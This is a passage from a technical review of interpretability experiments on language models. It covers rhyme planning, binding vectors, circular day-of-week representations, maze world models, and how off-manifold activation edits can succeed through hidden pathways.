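In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) followed Lindsey and colleagues' method more closely, using transcoders for two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one example, the prompt consists of three lines of verse and most of a fourth, which should rhyme with "about". Jacopin suppressed the features for that rhyme, injected a feature for "around" at each token in turn, and measured the probability of "around" as the next word. The probability stayed near 0.00000005 wherever the feature was injected, except at the final token, where it rose to 0.457.

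As in the original result, the intervention works at one position and fails at many others. But that position is the last token before the rhyme word, where even a model that improvises has to choose its word, so making it say "around" there requires no planning ahead. In a July 2026 correction, Jacopin reports that the newline has no causal effect in either model. The experiment therefore reproduces the sharp localisation but gives no evidence of an early plan.

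The figure 70% appears in both studies but measures different things. In Jacopin's sweep of Gemma 2 2B, it is the share of the 136 combinations that had their largest effect at the final token. In Lindsey and colleagues' study, it is the share of lines that ended with the injected word. Most of Jacopin's injections were weak, and only 9 of the 136 gave the injected word a probability of at least 0.1.

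### Does the rest of the line follow the plan?

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters and found forward planning but little backward planning. On couplets, the larger models behave roughly as the improvisation account describes. They start the second line with little sign of a target word. Near the end of that line, features that mark the approaching line break cause the model to attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound.

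The researchers multiplied the features for the original rhyme sound by −3 and raised those for a new sound to seven times their usual activation, settings they found by manual search. The 14-billion-parameter model, which normally rhymed about 60% of the time, then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. To check for backward planning, they removed the last word from the steered line and from the original line and asked the model, still steered, to complete each. If the model had chosen the earlier words in the steered line to fit the new rhyme, that line should have led to the rhyme more often, but both lines led to it equally often.

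Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with a different test. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, so that the prompt no longer showed a couplet, and had the model predict the missing word. Every model predicted the original rhyme more often than chance, and after steering, it predicted the new rhyme about as often as it had the original. The studies may not conflict as much as their conclusions suggest. A phrase like "bathed in a golden" almost determines the next word, even if the model settled on "light" only a few tokens earlier. Maar and colleagues found two attention heads in Gemma2 9B that account for 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four examples, and these mostly matter towards the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen also found features for a specific upcoming word in some of the largest model's couplets, often just before set phrases such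 as "in the night". Both sets of results are consistent with a model that prepares its rhyme a few words ahead, a shorter distance than Lindsey and colleagues report for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Planning one token ahead is easier to establish. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" before it can write "accountant". Qwen3 14B usually wrote "an", while the smallest models always wrote "a". Hanna and Ameisen found features for "accountant" that were active before the article. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely when the model had been wrong.

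They also tested a rival explanation, that the "accountant" features happen to push the output directly towards "an". When they froze all other features, leaving only this direct push, the effect became much weaker. The influence therefore passes mostly through other features, including some that promote the article.

### Changing a rhyme or breaking it

Patching in a real rhyme and injecting a word that doesn't rhyme test different things. Ma and Rui's patch inserts an activation that the model computed on a similar line, and the model then writes a line that rhymes with "fear", as it often does. Lindsey and colleagues' "green" edit pushes the model toward an ending that nothing in the first line would lead it to choose. The table shows what four accounts of the newline predict for each intervention.

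| Account | Newline patched from a line with another rhyme | "Green" injected at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| The model ignores the newline and looks back at the last word when it needs a rhyme | Old rhyme | Old rhyme |
| The newline holds only the sound to rhyme with | New rhyme | Old rhyme |
| The newline holds a chosen word, which affects only the end of the line | New rhyme | Ends in "green", with the middle unchanged |
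| The newline holds a chosen word, which shapes the whole line | New rhyme | Ends in "green", with a middle that leads up to it |

A successful patch contradicts only the account in which the model ignores the newline. It doesn't distinguish a stored sound from a stored word, because both change when the first line changes. The "green" edit does, because no sound in the first line leads to that word. The rewritten lines are also evidence against a plan that affects only the ending. But these results come from different models. The patching result is from Gemma-3-27B and leaves open whether the newline holds a sound or a word. The evidence for a stored word is from Claude 3.5 Haiku, in edits that set features to unnatural values.

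The "green" edit allows sharper predictions but puts the model in a more unusual internal state. The activations at the earlier tokens still promote a rhyme with "grab it", while the edited activations at the newline promote a word that doesn't rhyme. A model that almost never plans a non-rhyme may handle this conflict through a mechanism it doesn't use for ordinary couplets. Patching with a natural activation carries less of this risk.

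Replacing "rabbit" with "habit" would be a good test for two reasons. The words share a sound, so the line should not change if the newline holds only the sound, and the model was already considering "habit" as an ending. Lindsey and colleagues came close to this test when they suppressed "rabbit" and the line ended in "habit" instead. Patching in the newline activation from a first line that naturally leads to "habit" would be cleaner, because it avoids negative feature values.

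## Do networks respond correctly to internal values that no input produces?

The impossible Othello boards combined familiar values in unfamiliar ways. Some hypotheses also describe the structure of a variable, such as a line, a circle or a set of independent switches, and so predict what happens at unobserved values. If the adding network represents the sums from 0 to 18 at equal steps along a line, a researcher can test the line at 9.5, between observed values (interpolation), or at 25, beyond them (extrapolation).

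Researchers have tested this on vectors that pair names with places, on days of the week arranged in a circle, and on a network's internal map of a maze. In each case the network responded as predicted to only some of the new values.

### Vectors that pair names with places

Suppose a prompt states that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, then asks which city Bob lives in. The model has to keep track of which person goes with which country. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that it marks both members of a pair with binding vectors, which it adds to their activations:

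activation of the *k*-th country = (vector for that country) + (binding vector for countries in pair *k*).

Names also have their own binding vectors. The model answers the question by selecting the country whose binding vector matches Bob's.

A simpler alternative explanation is that the model matches the second name with the second country by their positions in the text. Feng and Steinhardt tested this by changing the positions that attention assigns to the activations while leaving the activations as they were. The answers barely changed, even when the two names swapped positions.

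To edit the marks, they used 500 samples to calculate the average activation for each country, then subtracted the first country's average from the second's. They added this difference to the first country's activation and subtracted it from the second's. If the hypothesis is right, the model should now pair Alice with Thailand. The same edit to the names should reverse the pairs, and making both edits should restore them. The table shows how often Meta's LLaMA-30b still answered according to the original pairs.

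| Edit | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries' marks swapped | 0% | 3% |
| Names' marks swapped | 0% | 1% |
| Both swapped | 97% | 99% |
| Random vectors of the same length | 97–98% | 100% |

### New marks from the same subspace

These swaps only exchange marks that the model itself produced. Feng and Steinhardt also asked whether the marks form a continuous subspace, in which case a newly constructed vector should work too. Alternatively, the model might have a fixed set of marks, one for each position in the list. It would then treat a new vector as the nearest mark in the set or fail to use it.

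They tested this on the smaller LLaMA-13b:

1. In a prompt with two pairs, subtract the difference vectors from the second pair, so that both pairs carry the same mark. Accuracy falls to chance, which is 50%.
2. From prompts with three pairs, calculate how the second and third marks differ from the first. Build new marks as weighted sums of these two differences, with the same weights for the name and the country.
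3. Give one pair a fixed new mark, vary the other pair's mark across a grid, and measure accuracy at each point.

Accuracy was high whenever the two new marks were far enough apart, even with negative weights and outside the triangle formed by the three original marks. It stayed near 50% when they were close together. Accuracy was therefore limited by the distance between the two new marks, not by their distance from the observed ones. This counts against the model using a fixed stock of marks, because it should then be unable to distinguish two vectors nearest to the same stored mark, however far apart they are. But the grid covers only one plane, and the test only requires the model to tell two pairs apart.

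Vectors from outside the subspace failed. In prompts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the marks, which are the vectors that show which name goes with which country. Accuracy was 88% with marks from the same task and 31% with random vectors, where chance is 33%. Marks from other tasks often worked, giving 80% accuracy when they came from a task about people's favourite foods and 71% when they came from one about coloured shapes. Random vectors may fail because the name and the country in a pair carry different vectors, and the model must have learned which ones belong together. The weighted sums preserve that relation.

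The mechanism also has limits that these edits don't test. Feng and Steinhardt found that a 13-billion-parameter model tied each answer letter directly to its option text on a multiple-choice task. They copied activations from a prompt with the letters exchanged, using only the last part of the word "Negative" and the space after it. If the model had used binding vectors, this should have changed nothing, because those tokens and their pair number were the same in both prompts. Instead, the model's answers almost completely reversed.

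*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) examines how retrieval by a group's place in the list, a mechanism closely related to the binding vector, fails as the number of groups in a prompt grows. It proposes two additional mechanisms. In the lexical mechanism, the model outputs the member of whichever group contains the queried word. In the reflexive mechanism, the answer carries a pointer to itself, which stops working if a researcher patches it into a prompt that doesn't contain the answer. Feng and Steinhardt's edits covered two or three pairs, so their results may not apply to longer lists.

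### Days of the week on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the activations for the days of the week lie in calendar order around a circle. Months form a circle too. To test whether the models use these circles, they wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of the 49 weekday prompts and 125 of the 144 month prompts correctly. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right, so a model can have the circles without being able to do the task.

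The researchers trained a linear probe to map the activation for day number α (from 0 to 6) to the point (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7). They then replaced the activation's position on the circle with that of another day and set everything else in the activation to its average over the prompts. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as patching in the other day's whole activation.

Engels and colleagues next moved the activation to points where no day had been. They tried 100 angles at each of 21 distances from the circle's centre, from zero to twice the radius, and recorded which day Mistral scored highest. If the angle represents the day, changing the angle should change the answer, and changing the distance should not. They conclude that the angle does encode the day.

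This sweep can't show that the circle is continuous, because the recorded answer is always one of seven days, and a model with seven separate states would also divide the plane into seven wedges. Engels and colleagues relied on an observation as evidence of continuity. When they wrote "very early" or "very late" before a day, its activation shifted towards the previous or the next day, as it would if the circle represented time.

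### Between Monday and Tuesday

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, edited activations to test whether the circle is continuous. If it is, equal steps around it should have roughly equal effects. If it consists of seven states, a step should have little effect near a day and a large effect midway between two days. They fitted a smooth curve through the average activations of the seven days in Llama-3.1-8B and moved the activation along it at layer 2. The output changed in jumps, with little change near each day. The regions of low sensitivity also extended inwards and outwards from each day, like spokes, which fits Engels and colleagues' finding that the angle matters more than the radius.

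They then looked for something that the gaps between days might represent.

- Time of day: in sentences that give a clock time and a day, the time shifted the day's angle by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of an hour by less than 0.02 hours. Equally large edits outside the circle's plane, towards "early" or "late", changed it by 1.8 and 1.1 hours.
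- Uncertainty: when a sentence was undecided between two days, as in "usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation moved towards the centre along one day's spoke instead of around the circle.
- Ordinary text: activations from web text were widely scattered, but most of the scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together. Once the researchers subtracted that shift, seven separate clusters remained.

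These results differ from those in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, where steering along a similar curve moved probability smoothly from each day to the next. Gupta and colleagues attribute the difference to the layer being edited. The smooth result came from layer 28, near the output, where a change in the activation translates almost directly into a change in the scores. Edits at layer 2 on the same type of prompt again produced jumps.

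The same steering paper also found that the angle alone doesn't predict the answer inside the circle. When activations were moved in a straight line between two days, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the midpoint unrelated words sometimes became more probable than any single day. If the days were evenly spaced and only the angle mattered, Wednesday or Thursday would be the most probable day for about the middle 29% of a line from Tuesday to Friday.

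Gupta and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their evidence for separate states. Low sensitivity may not reliably identify natural activations, and the scores for weekday names account for much, but not all, of the pattern. Weekdays are also discrete, so continuous concepts such as colour might behave differently.

### Does the model calculate on the circle?

Engels and colleagues describe the circles as the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. The obvious mechanism would be a rotation, in which the model starts at August and turns six steps to reach February. It could also convert August to 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February. If an edit replaces August with another month at the start, both mechanisms give the same answer as each other, so the successful circle edits can't distinguish them.

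The accounts differ on what the model holds after adding. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B by patching activations between month questions and ordinary sums. They used distributed alignment search to find the directions to patch separately for each task, so the patches between tasks were new tests. Patching from "6+8=" into a month question at layer 18 made the model answer "February" about as reliably as it answers month questions without an edit. Patching from "six months after August" into a sum produced 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. Counting answers with these extra hundreds, the model gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases. Month questions with sums of 9 and 21 both have the answer September, but patching from them into ordinary sums produced different numbers.

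This is strong evidence against rotation in that model, because a position on a circle of twelve months can't distinguish 9 from 21. The circle still helps represent the input, and circular structure reappears at the last token in layers 22 to 25, after the addition. Engels and colleagues studied Mistral 7B and the earlier Llama 3 8B, which may not use the same mechanism.

### Adding connections to a maze

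In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to find paths through mazes written as text. Each input lists the connections between neighbouring cells, separated by semicolons, then the start and the target. The researchers examined two networks, Stan and Terry. Stan uses learned position embeddings, a separate vector for each place in the text, while Terry uses a rotary scheme that encodes positions inside attention.

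The researchers looked for the internal maze with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each activation from a small number of features. In Terry, one feature at a connection's semicolon records that connection. Stan uses a feature specific to the connection together with a general one that appears for all connections. The hypothesis is that these features act as separate switches, which later layers read to choose a path. If so, switching on an extra connection should redirect the path, even if the maze then has more connections than any in training. Under a rival account, the later layers have learned to handle only the numbers of connections that occurred in training, so one more should disrupt them.

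For each connection, Spies and colleagues edited 200 examples. To add a connection, they raised its feature to the highest value observed in a small dataset. They did this at every semicolon because a connection missing from the text has no semicolon of its own. In an ordinary input the feature is active in only one place, so the edit creates an unusual context even when the new maze is simple.

In Stan, 35% of the additions had the predicted effect. Stan failed when given the larger maze as text, because its position embeddings don't work for inputs longer than those in training. The later layers can therefore use a larger maze that the early layers can't build from text. Testing Stan on longer inputs would have underestimated what the later layers can do. But the remaining 65% of the additions failed, which is a poor result if the features act as independent switches. The size of the edit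 also mattered, since setting features to a fixed value of 10 mostly worked less well.

Adding connections worked better than removing them. All removals failed in Stan, but this is weak evidence about its internal maze, because the text in those tests contained one connection too many and Stan already failed on such inputs. The evidence for the asymmetry therefore comes from Terry, where additions were also more effective. Spies and colleagues suggest that the network relies more on the presence of a connection than on its absence. Another possible reason is that no text contradicts an added connection, while a removed one is still written in the input, where later layers could read it again, much as a later layer of Othello-GPT restored a disc's old colour.

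## How can an edit give the predicted result through the wrong mechanism?

Training corrects a network only on the activations that its training inputs produce, but the trained weights determine an output for every activation, including off-manifold ones that no input produces. An off-manifold activation may therefore trigger a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. If this pathway happens to give the predicted output, the result is a wrong-mechanism success. This objection applies to the edits to impossible Othello boards and to rhyme plans, and to many swaps between two ordinary inputs.

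### A hidden pathway in three numbers

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a very small network to show how this can happen. In a slight variant of it, the network sorts inputs into two classes, plus and minus, and its activation consists of three numbers (*d*, *p*, *a*):

- *d* is 1 for plus and −1 for minus, but the output does not depend on it;
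- *p* is 0 on every input, although the output would change if *p* did;
- *a* is 1 for plus and −1 for minus, and the output depends on it.

The output is *a* + 3*p*, and a positive output means plus. The only natural activations are (1, 0, 1), which gives 1, and (−1, 0, −1), which gives −1.

Suppose a researcher thinks the network stores the class along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 and tests this by patching that direction from a plus case into a minus case.

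1. Measure both activations along the direction. The plus case gives 1/√2 and the minus case gives −1/√2.
2. Multiply the difference, √2, by the direction, which gives (1, 1, 0).
3. Add this to the minus activation, which gives (−1, 0, −1) + (1, 1, 0) = (0, 1, −1).
4. Calculate the new output, −1 + 3 × 1 = 2, where the unedited network gave −1.

The answer flips to plus, as the researcher predicted, but the hypothesis is wrong. The output doesn't depend on *d*, and *a* still has its value for minus. The flip comes entirely from *p*, which never varies on natural inputs.

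The patch moves *p* because it changes the activation along one diagonal only. It sets *d* + *p* to 1, the value from the plus case, and leaves *d* − *p* at −1, the value from the minus case, so *d* becomes 0 and *p* becomes 1. On natural inputs, *d* + *p* and *d* − *p* are always equal because *p* is 0.

Other patches at the same place do not change the output. Patching *d* alone gives (1, 0, −1) and an output of −1. Patching *p* alone replaces 0 with 0. Patching both with their full values from the plus case also gives (1, 0, −1). So patching a single direction that combines *d* and *p* can change the answer even though patching both numbers in full does not.

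Makelov and colleagues call a direction like *d* causally disconnected, meaning no change along it affects the output. They call a direction like *p* dormant, meaning that swapping its natural values has almost no effect, but setting it to some other value would. In their original network, the weight on *p* is 2 and the patched output is exactly 1, the same as for a natural plus case. So you can't always detect the problem from the size of the output either.

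### The same pattern in GPT-2

A transformer's feed-forward layers allow many such combinations. In GPT-2 small, each of these layers computes 3,072 neuron values and multiplies them by a matrix to get the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream. The matrix maps at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron values, three quarters of the total, to zero, so these dimensions are causally disconnected. Dormant directions exist too, because the layer can write any vector to the residual stream if its neurons take suitable values.

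Makelov and colleagues expect a misleading direction in any feed-forward layer that plays no part in a task but sits between two components that do, if those components pass a feature through the residual stream. The feature is part of the layer's input, so the layer's neuron values vary with it, including along directions that have no effect on the layer's output.

Makelov and colleagues tested this on sentences that mention Mary and John and then describe John giving something to someone, which the model should complete with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already traced how GPT-2 small does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use this record to copy the other name. The feed-forward part of layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads and contributes very little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed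 alignment search to find two directions for the position of the repeated name, one in the feed-forward neuron values of layer 8 and one in the residual stream after layer 8. They then patched each direction between sentences that list the names in opposite orders, which should make the model answer "John".

The table shows how far the patch reduced the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names, and how often the answer changed to the wrong name. A reduction of more than 100% means that the wrong name scored higher on average.

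| What the researchers patched | Reduction in the gap | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron values: the direction they found | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Neuron values: that direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Neuron values: all of them | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: the direction they found | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: that direction without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
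| Residual stream: all of it | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the neuron values, the effect of patching the direction depends heavily on the direction's ignored part and is larger than the effect of patching all the neurons together, as in the three-number network. In the residual stream, where the ignored part is what the three main name-copying heads do not read, the effect barely depends on it. Makelov and colleagues' explanation for the difference is that every component adds its output for the last token to this stream, so no earlier component can bypass the patch.

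Overfitting cannot explain the result for the neuron values, because the direction also worked on new names, objects, places and sentence templates. A search also found a direction with an even stronger effect after the layer's weights were replaced with random ones. The existence of such a direction is therefore not evidence of what the layer learned in training.

They found a stronger version of this pattern when editing facts. In GPT-2 XL, a larger model, they searched for directions that would change an answer, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower from "Paris" to "Rome". The directions changed answers, but the effect vanished without the ignored part, and patching all the neurons did almost nothing.

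This may explain why other researchers found that ROME, which rewrites a fact by making a small change to one layer's weights, works even in layers that don't appear to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention on a single direction. That intervention also stops working without its ignored part. Such an edit can therefore succeed by creating a new route to the answer.

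### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed distributed alignment search, dispute this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They agree that the geometry is common but deny that it is an illusion, and they make four main objections.

Wu and colleagues argue that the test for an illusion also rejects good explanations. The test removes the ignored part of a direction and checks whether the effect survives. They apply it to *a*, the direction that carries the signal in the original three-number network, whose output is *a* + 2*p*. Patching the value of *a* from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. After they remove the ignored part, the patch changes the output only to 1.8, so it has lost 80% of its effect.

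This calculation depends on whether the direction is scaled back to length 1 after part of it is removed. Wu and colleagues do not rescale it. Makelov and colleagues do, and the output is then 5 again. (Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would increase the loss, but it does not in this network.) However, the rescaled test is no better here. Because the output is a single number, only one direction affects it, and every direction put through the test ends up as that one, so the misleading direction passes too. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect and the genuine one only 20%. The small network is therefore a poor place to judge the test, whereas in GPT-2 the test clearly separated the two directions in the table.

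Wu and colleagues also argue that the patch reveals real structure. The original output, *a* + 2*p*, can be written as *a* + (*d* + *p*) − (*d* − *p*). On any input *x*, all three terms equal *x*, so the network computes *x* + *x* − *x*. On this description, the misleading direction is one of two copies of the input that normally cancel, and the patch changes only one of them.

Makelov and colleagues accept that the choice between the two descriptions is arbitrary in the small network. They think cancellation is the less likely explanation for GPT-2, because it would have to occur in almost every layer between two communicating components, and because the misleading directions appear even with random weights. Grant and colleagues also consider exact cancellation unlikely in practical models. On either description, though, the patched numbers contribute nothing to the answer on natural inputs,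 so the flip doesn't support the claim that the network normally gets the class from them.

Wu and colleagues' other two objections concern the experiments. They regard the 4.2% of changed answers as a failure to find anything, because GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right. When they repeated the search, editing the neuron values changed about 4% of answers and editing the residual stream changed 70%. They also criticise the score-based measure, because it can reach 50% when the probability of the right name falls only from 0.505 to 0.5025.

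That example is far from the actual experiment, however, in which GPT-2 favoured the right name by about 33 to 1 on average. A 46.7% reduction in the gap brings this down to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues point out that several components often contribute to the same signal, and that three with this effect would together change the answer. The direction has a substantial effect, but a researcher who only counted changed answers would probably have rejected it.

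The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger, because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction only has to produce the answer from the source prompt, so it requires no interesting mechanism and probably wouldn't work for any other fact.

### How common are wrong-mechanism successes?

Liu and Chen (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026) studied how often interventions give the predicted result through the wrong mechanism. They added hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. The researchers could switch the pathways off to see which successful interventions had depended on them.

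They then ran distributed alignment search on the altered models. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". When the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, 81% to 100% of the successes on this task came mainly through that pathway. On a subject-verb agreement task, the figure was at most 7% in GPT-2 small, whose own signal for that task is strong, but 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. These results show that a search will often use a hidden pathway if one is available and easier to use than the natural mechanism. They don't show how often such pathways arise in training.

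Liu and Chen examined the unaltered models. They counted a successful edit as suspicious if holding later neurons within the range seen on natural inputs removed most of the evidence for the answer, specifically more than the gap between the two answers on a typical natural prompt. For patching whole activations, adding mean differences and ordinary alignment search, at most 0.8% of successful edits were suspicious in any model and task.

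The exception came when Liu and Chen barred the search from the main directions in which the activations vary and from the direction that an ordinary search had found. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successes on verb agreement were then suspicious (49 of 154 in one setting). They call these cases candidates because nobody knows the true mechanism in an unaltered model. In Pythia-6.9B, the same kind of search succeeded 2,232 times with no suspicious cases, perhaps because the genuine signal extends beyond the excluded directions.

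The low rates apply to only one kind of hidden pathway. On the altered models, the check detected 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when individual neurons left their usual range, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unnatural. All these interventions also aimed at values that ordinary prompts produce, such as a plural subject, so they don't show how often an edit to an unreachable state, like an impossible board, succeeds through the wrong mechanism.

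### Harmless and pernicious shifts

As described earlier, Grant and colleagues found that several common interventions shift activations away from natural ones. Two of their three tests used published experiments. In one, they repeated Feng and Steinhardt's edit to the vectors that pair names with places, using Llama 3 8B. The other was a search for the variables that a language model uses in a numerical task. They compared the edited and natural activations with the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into the other.

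They stress that such a shift doesn't make a method invalid, because some shifts are harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activation *h* by a matrix *W*, and *v* is a direction that *W* ignores, then

*W*(*h* + *v*) = *Wh* + *Wv* = *Wh*.

Everything after the multiplication is the same as before. In the three-number network, changing *d* alone is harmless for this reason.

A harmless shift can also involve numbers that the network does use. Suppose a later layer responds only to the sign of a number *b*. On natural inputs, *b* is always positive, but it is small when another variable is low and large when that variable is high. If a researcher patches a small *b* into a run where the other variable is high, the resulting pair of values never occurs naturally. The output stays the same because the sign of *b* has not changed.

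Grant and colleagues call a shift pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway or changes behaviour in ways that the test doesn't reveal. In their main example, an activation has four numbers, and three units process it. Each unit outputs 0 if its sum is negative:

- unit 1 = max(0, 0.75*h*₁ + 0.25*h*₂ + 0.5*h*₄ − 0.5);
- unit 2 = max(0, *h*₂ − 0.5);
- unit 3 = max(0, *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄).

The score is the sum of the three outputs, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural activations. To turn B into A, the researcher adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

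| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edited B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Edited B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The edit works on both B activations, but through different units. One success comes from unit 1, which also responds to a natural A, and the other comes from unit 3, which is silent on all four natural activations. A researcher who looked only at the answers would miss this difference and report complete success. If the researcher moves the activation that turns on unit 3 to the nearest mixture of the two natural A activations, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the score falls to 0 and the edit fails.

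The same shift can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and a number that represents the context. When this number is below 0.75, the B activation that triggers unit 3 still gives A, as the researcher intended. Between 0.75 and 1, the edit produces C, which no natural activation would do at those values. A researcher who tested the edit only in contexts below 0.75 would miss this, and no one can test every context.

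Whether a shift does harm depends on the researcher's claim. The shift along *v* is harmless to claims about what the layer outputs, but not to claims about how individual weights produce that output. Similarly, a direction can control a model's behaviour through a hidden pathway, but the pathway undermines the mechanism hypothesis that the model normally uses that direction.

### When a true hypothesis fails the test

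Off-manifold edits can also make a true hypothesis look false. In the variant of the three-number network with output *a* + 3*p*, suppose a researcher correctly thinks that *a* carries the class and trains a probe to find its direction. Because *p* is 0 on all natural inputs, the probe is equally accurate whatever weight it gives to *p*. It might learn the weights (0, −0.2, 1). To change the answer from minus to plus, the researcher adds twice this direction, which raises *a* from −1 to 1 but also lowers *p* to −0.4. The output is 1 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.2, so the answer is still minus. The researcher may wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use *a*, when the edit failed only because it also changed *p*.

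Some indirect evidence suggests that this kind of damage matters. Grant and colleagues trained small classifiers on artificial activations, used alignment search on one group of classes, and tested the resulting maps on different classes. Across 30 maps, those whose edits moved activations further from natural ones tended to be less accurate on the new classes, and the distance accounted for about 73% of the variation in accuracy. This correlation comes from a simple artificial setting and doesn't establish that the distance caused the lower accuracy.

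An edit can also change a variable without changing the answer. The network may store the variable in a second place, or later components may restore the original value, as happened when a later layer of Othello-GPT changed an edited disc back to its old colour. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and colleagues on backup components, which are normally inactive but take over when a researcher removes another component. These backups are also hidden pathways, but they restore the old answer instead of producing the predicted one. They complicate Liu and Chen's check as well, because holding neurons within their natural range can trigger compensation in later layers, so some of the cases the check marks as suspicious may be false alarms.

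Both errors make a test less informative. With the invented numbers for the adding network, a correct result after setting the sum to 25 raised the probability of the addition hypothesis from 0.51 to 0.94, and a wrong result lowered it to 0.18. If a hidden pathway gives a network with stored answers a 30% chance of producing 28, rather than 5%, a correct result raises the probability only to 0.74. If damage or repair instead cuts the chance that a true hypothesis passes from 80% to 50%, a wrong result lowers the probability only to 0.35.

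## Can wrong-mechanism successes be detected or prevented?

In an ordinary network, nobody knows which successful edits worked through the wrong mechanism, so nobody can measure how well a detector finds them. Liu and Chen can measure this in their altered models because they can switch off the pathways they planted and see which successes depended on them. Their September 2026 preprint covers 1,405,500 edits in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, across 928 configurations of model, task, edited position, pathway type and random seed.

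### How the planted pathways work

Each altered model contains 24 planted units. A unit reads the input *x* of a feed-forward layer that comes after the edit, and computes

output = max(0, *u* · *x* − *b*),

where *u* is a direction and *b* is a threshold above the highest value of *u* · *x* on any benchmark prompt. The unit therefore outputs exactly 0 on every benchmark prompt. It switches on only if an edit pushes the layer's input further along *u* than any of those prompts does. Half of the directions are ones along which natural activations vary a lot, so an edit can trigger the unit by overshooting. Along the other half they hardly vary, like *p* in the three-number network.

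Liu and Chen connected these units to the answer in four ways. The units either add directly to the scores of possible next tokens or drive existing neurons: one, 64, or 128 that are kept within their natural ranges. In the first three designs, at least one unit or neuron does something it never does on the benchmark prompts. In the fourth, every neuron has an ordinary value and only the combination is unusual.

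### Distance at the edited position

The obvious way to look for wrong-mechanism successes is to measure how far the edited activation lies from natural ones. Liu and Chen tried both the distance to the nearest natural activation and the local-PCA distance, which is the distance to a flat surface fitted through the 30 nearest natural activations.

They scored each detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine success. A perfect detector gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. For example, if a detector's score is the distance from natural activations, three wrong-mechanism successes might lie at distances 1, 2 and 4, and two genuine successes at 3 and 5. The wrong-mechanism success is further away in only one of the six possible pairs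 (4 against 3), so the AUROC is 1/6, or about 0.17.

On the task of choosing "he" or "she", both distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model, and neither scored above 0.62 on any task. A score well below 0.5 means wrong-mechanism successes usually lie closer to natural activations than genuine ones do. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can change the decision after a small, ordinary-looking edit, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

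The nearest-neighbour distance is somewhat informative. Among all edits, including failed ones, it scored 0.53 to 0.84 at identifying those in which a planted pathway supplied most of the decision. But interpreting a success requires telling it apart from other successes, which the distance fails to do.

Distance also treats harmless shifts like harmful ones. In a small artificial network, Liu and Chen set each detector's threshold so that it caught 90% of the harmful cases. The distances then also flagged 93% to 100% of shifts that had no effect on later layers. Grant and colleagues propose a procedure that deals with this problem:

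1. Fit a flat surface through the natural activations nearest to the edited one.
2. Find *v*, the part of the edited activation that sticks out from the surface.
3. Add *v* to many other natural activations, and call the shift harmful if any output changes by more than a set tolerance.

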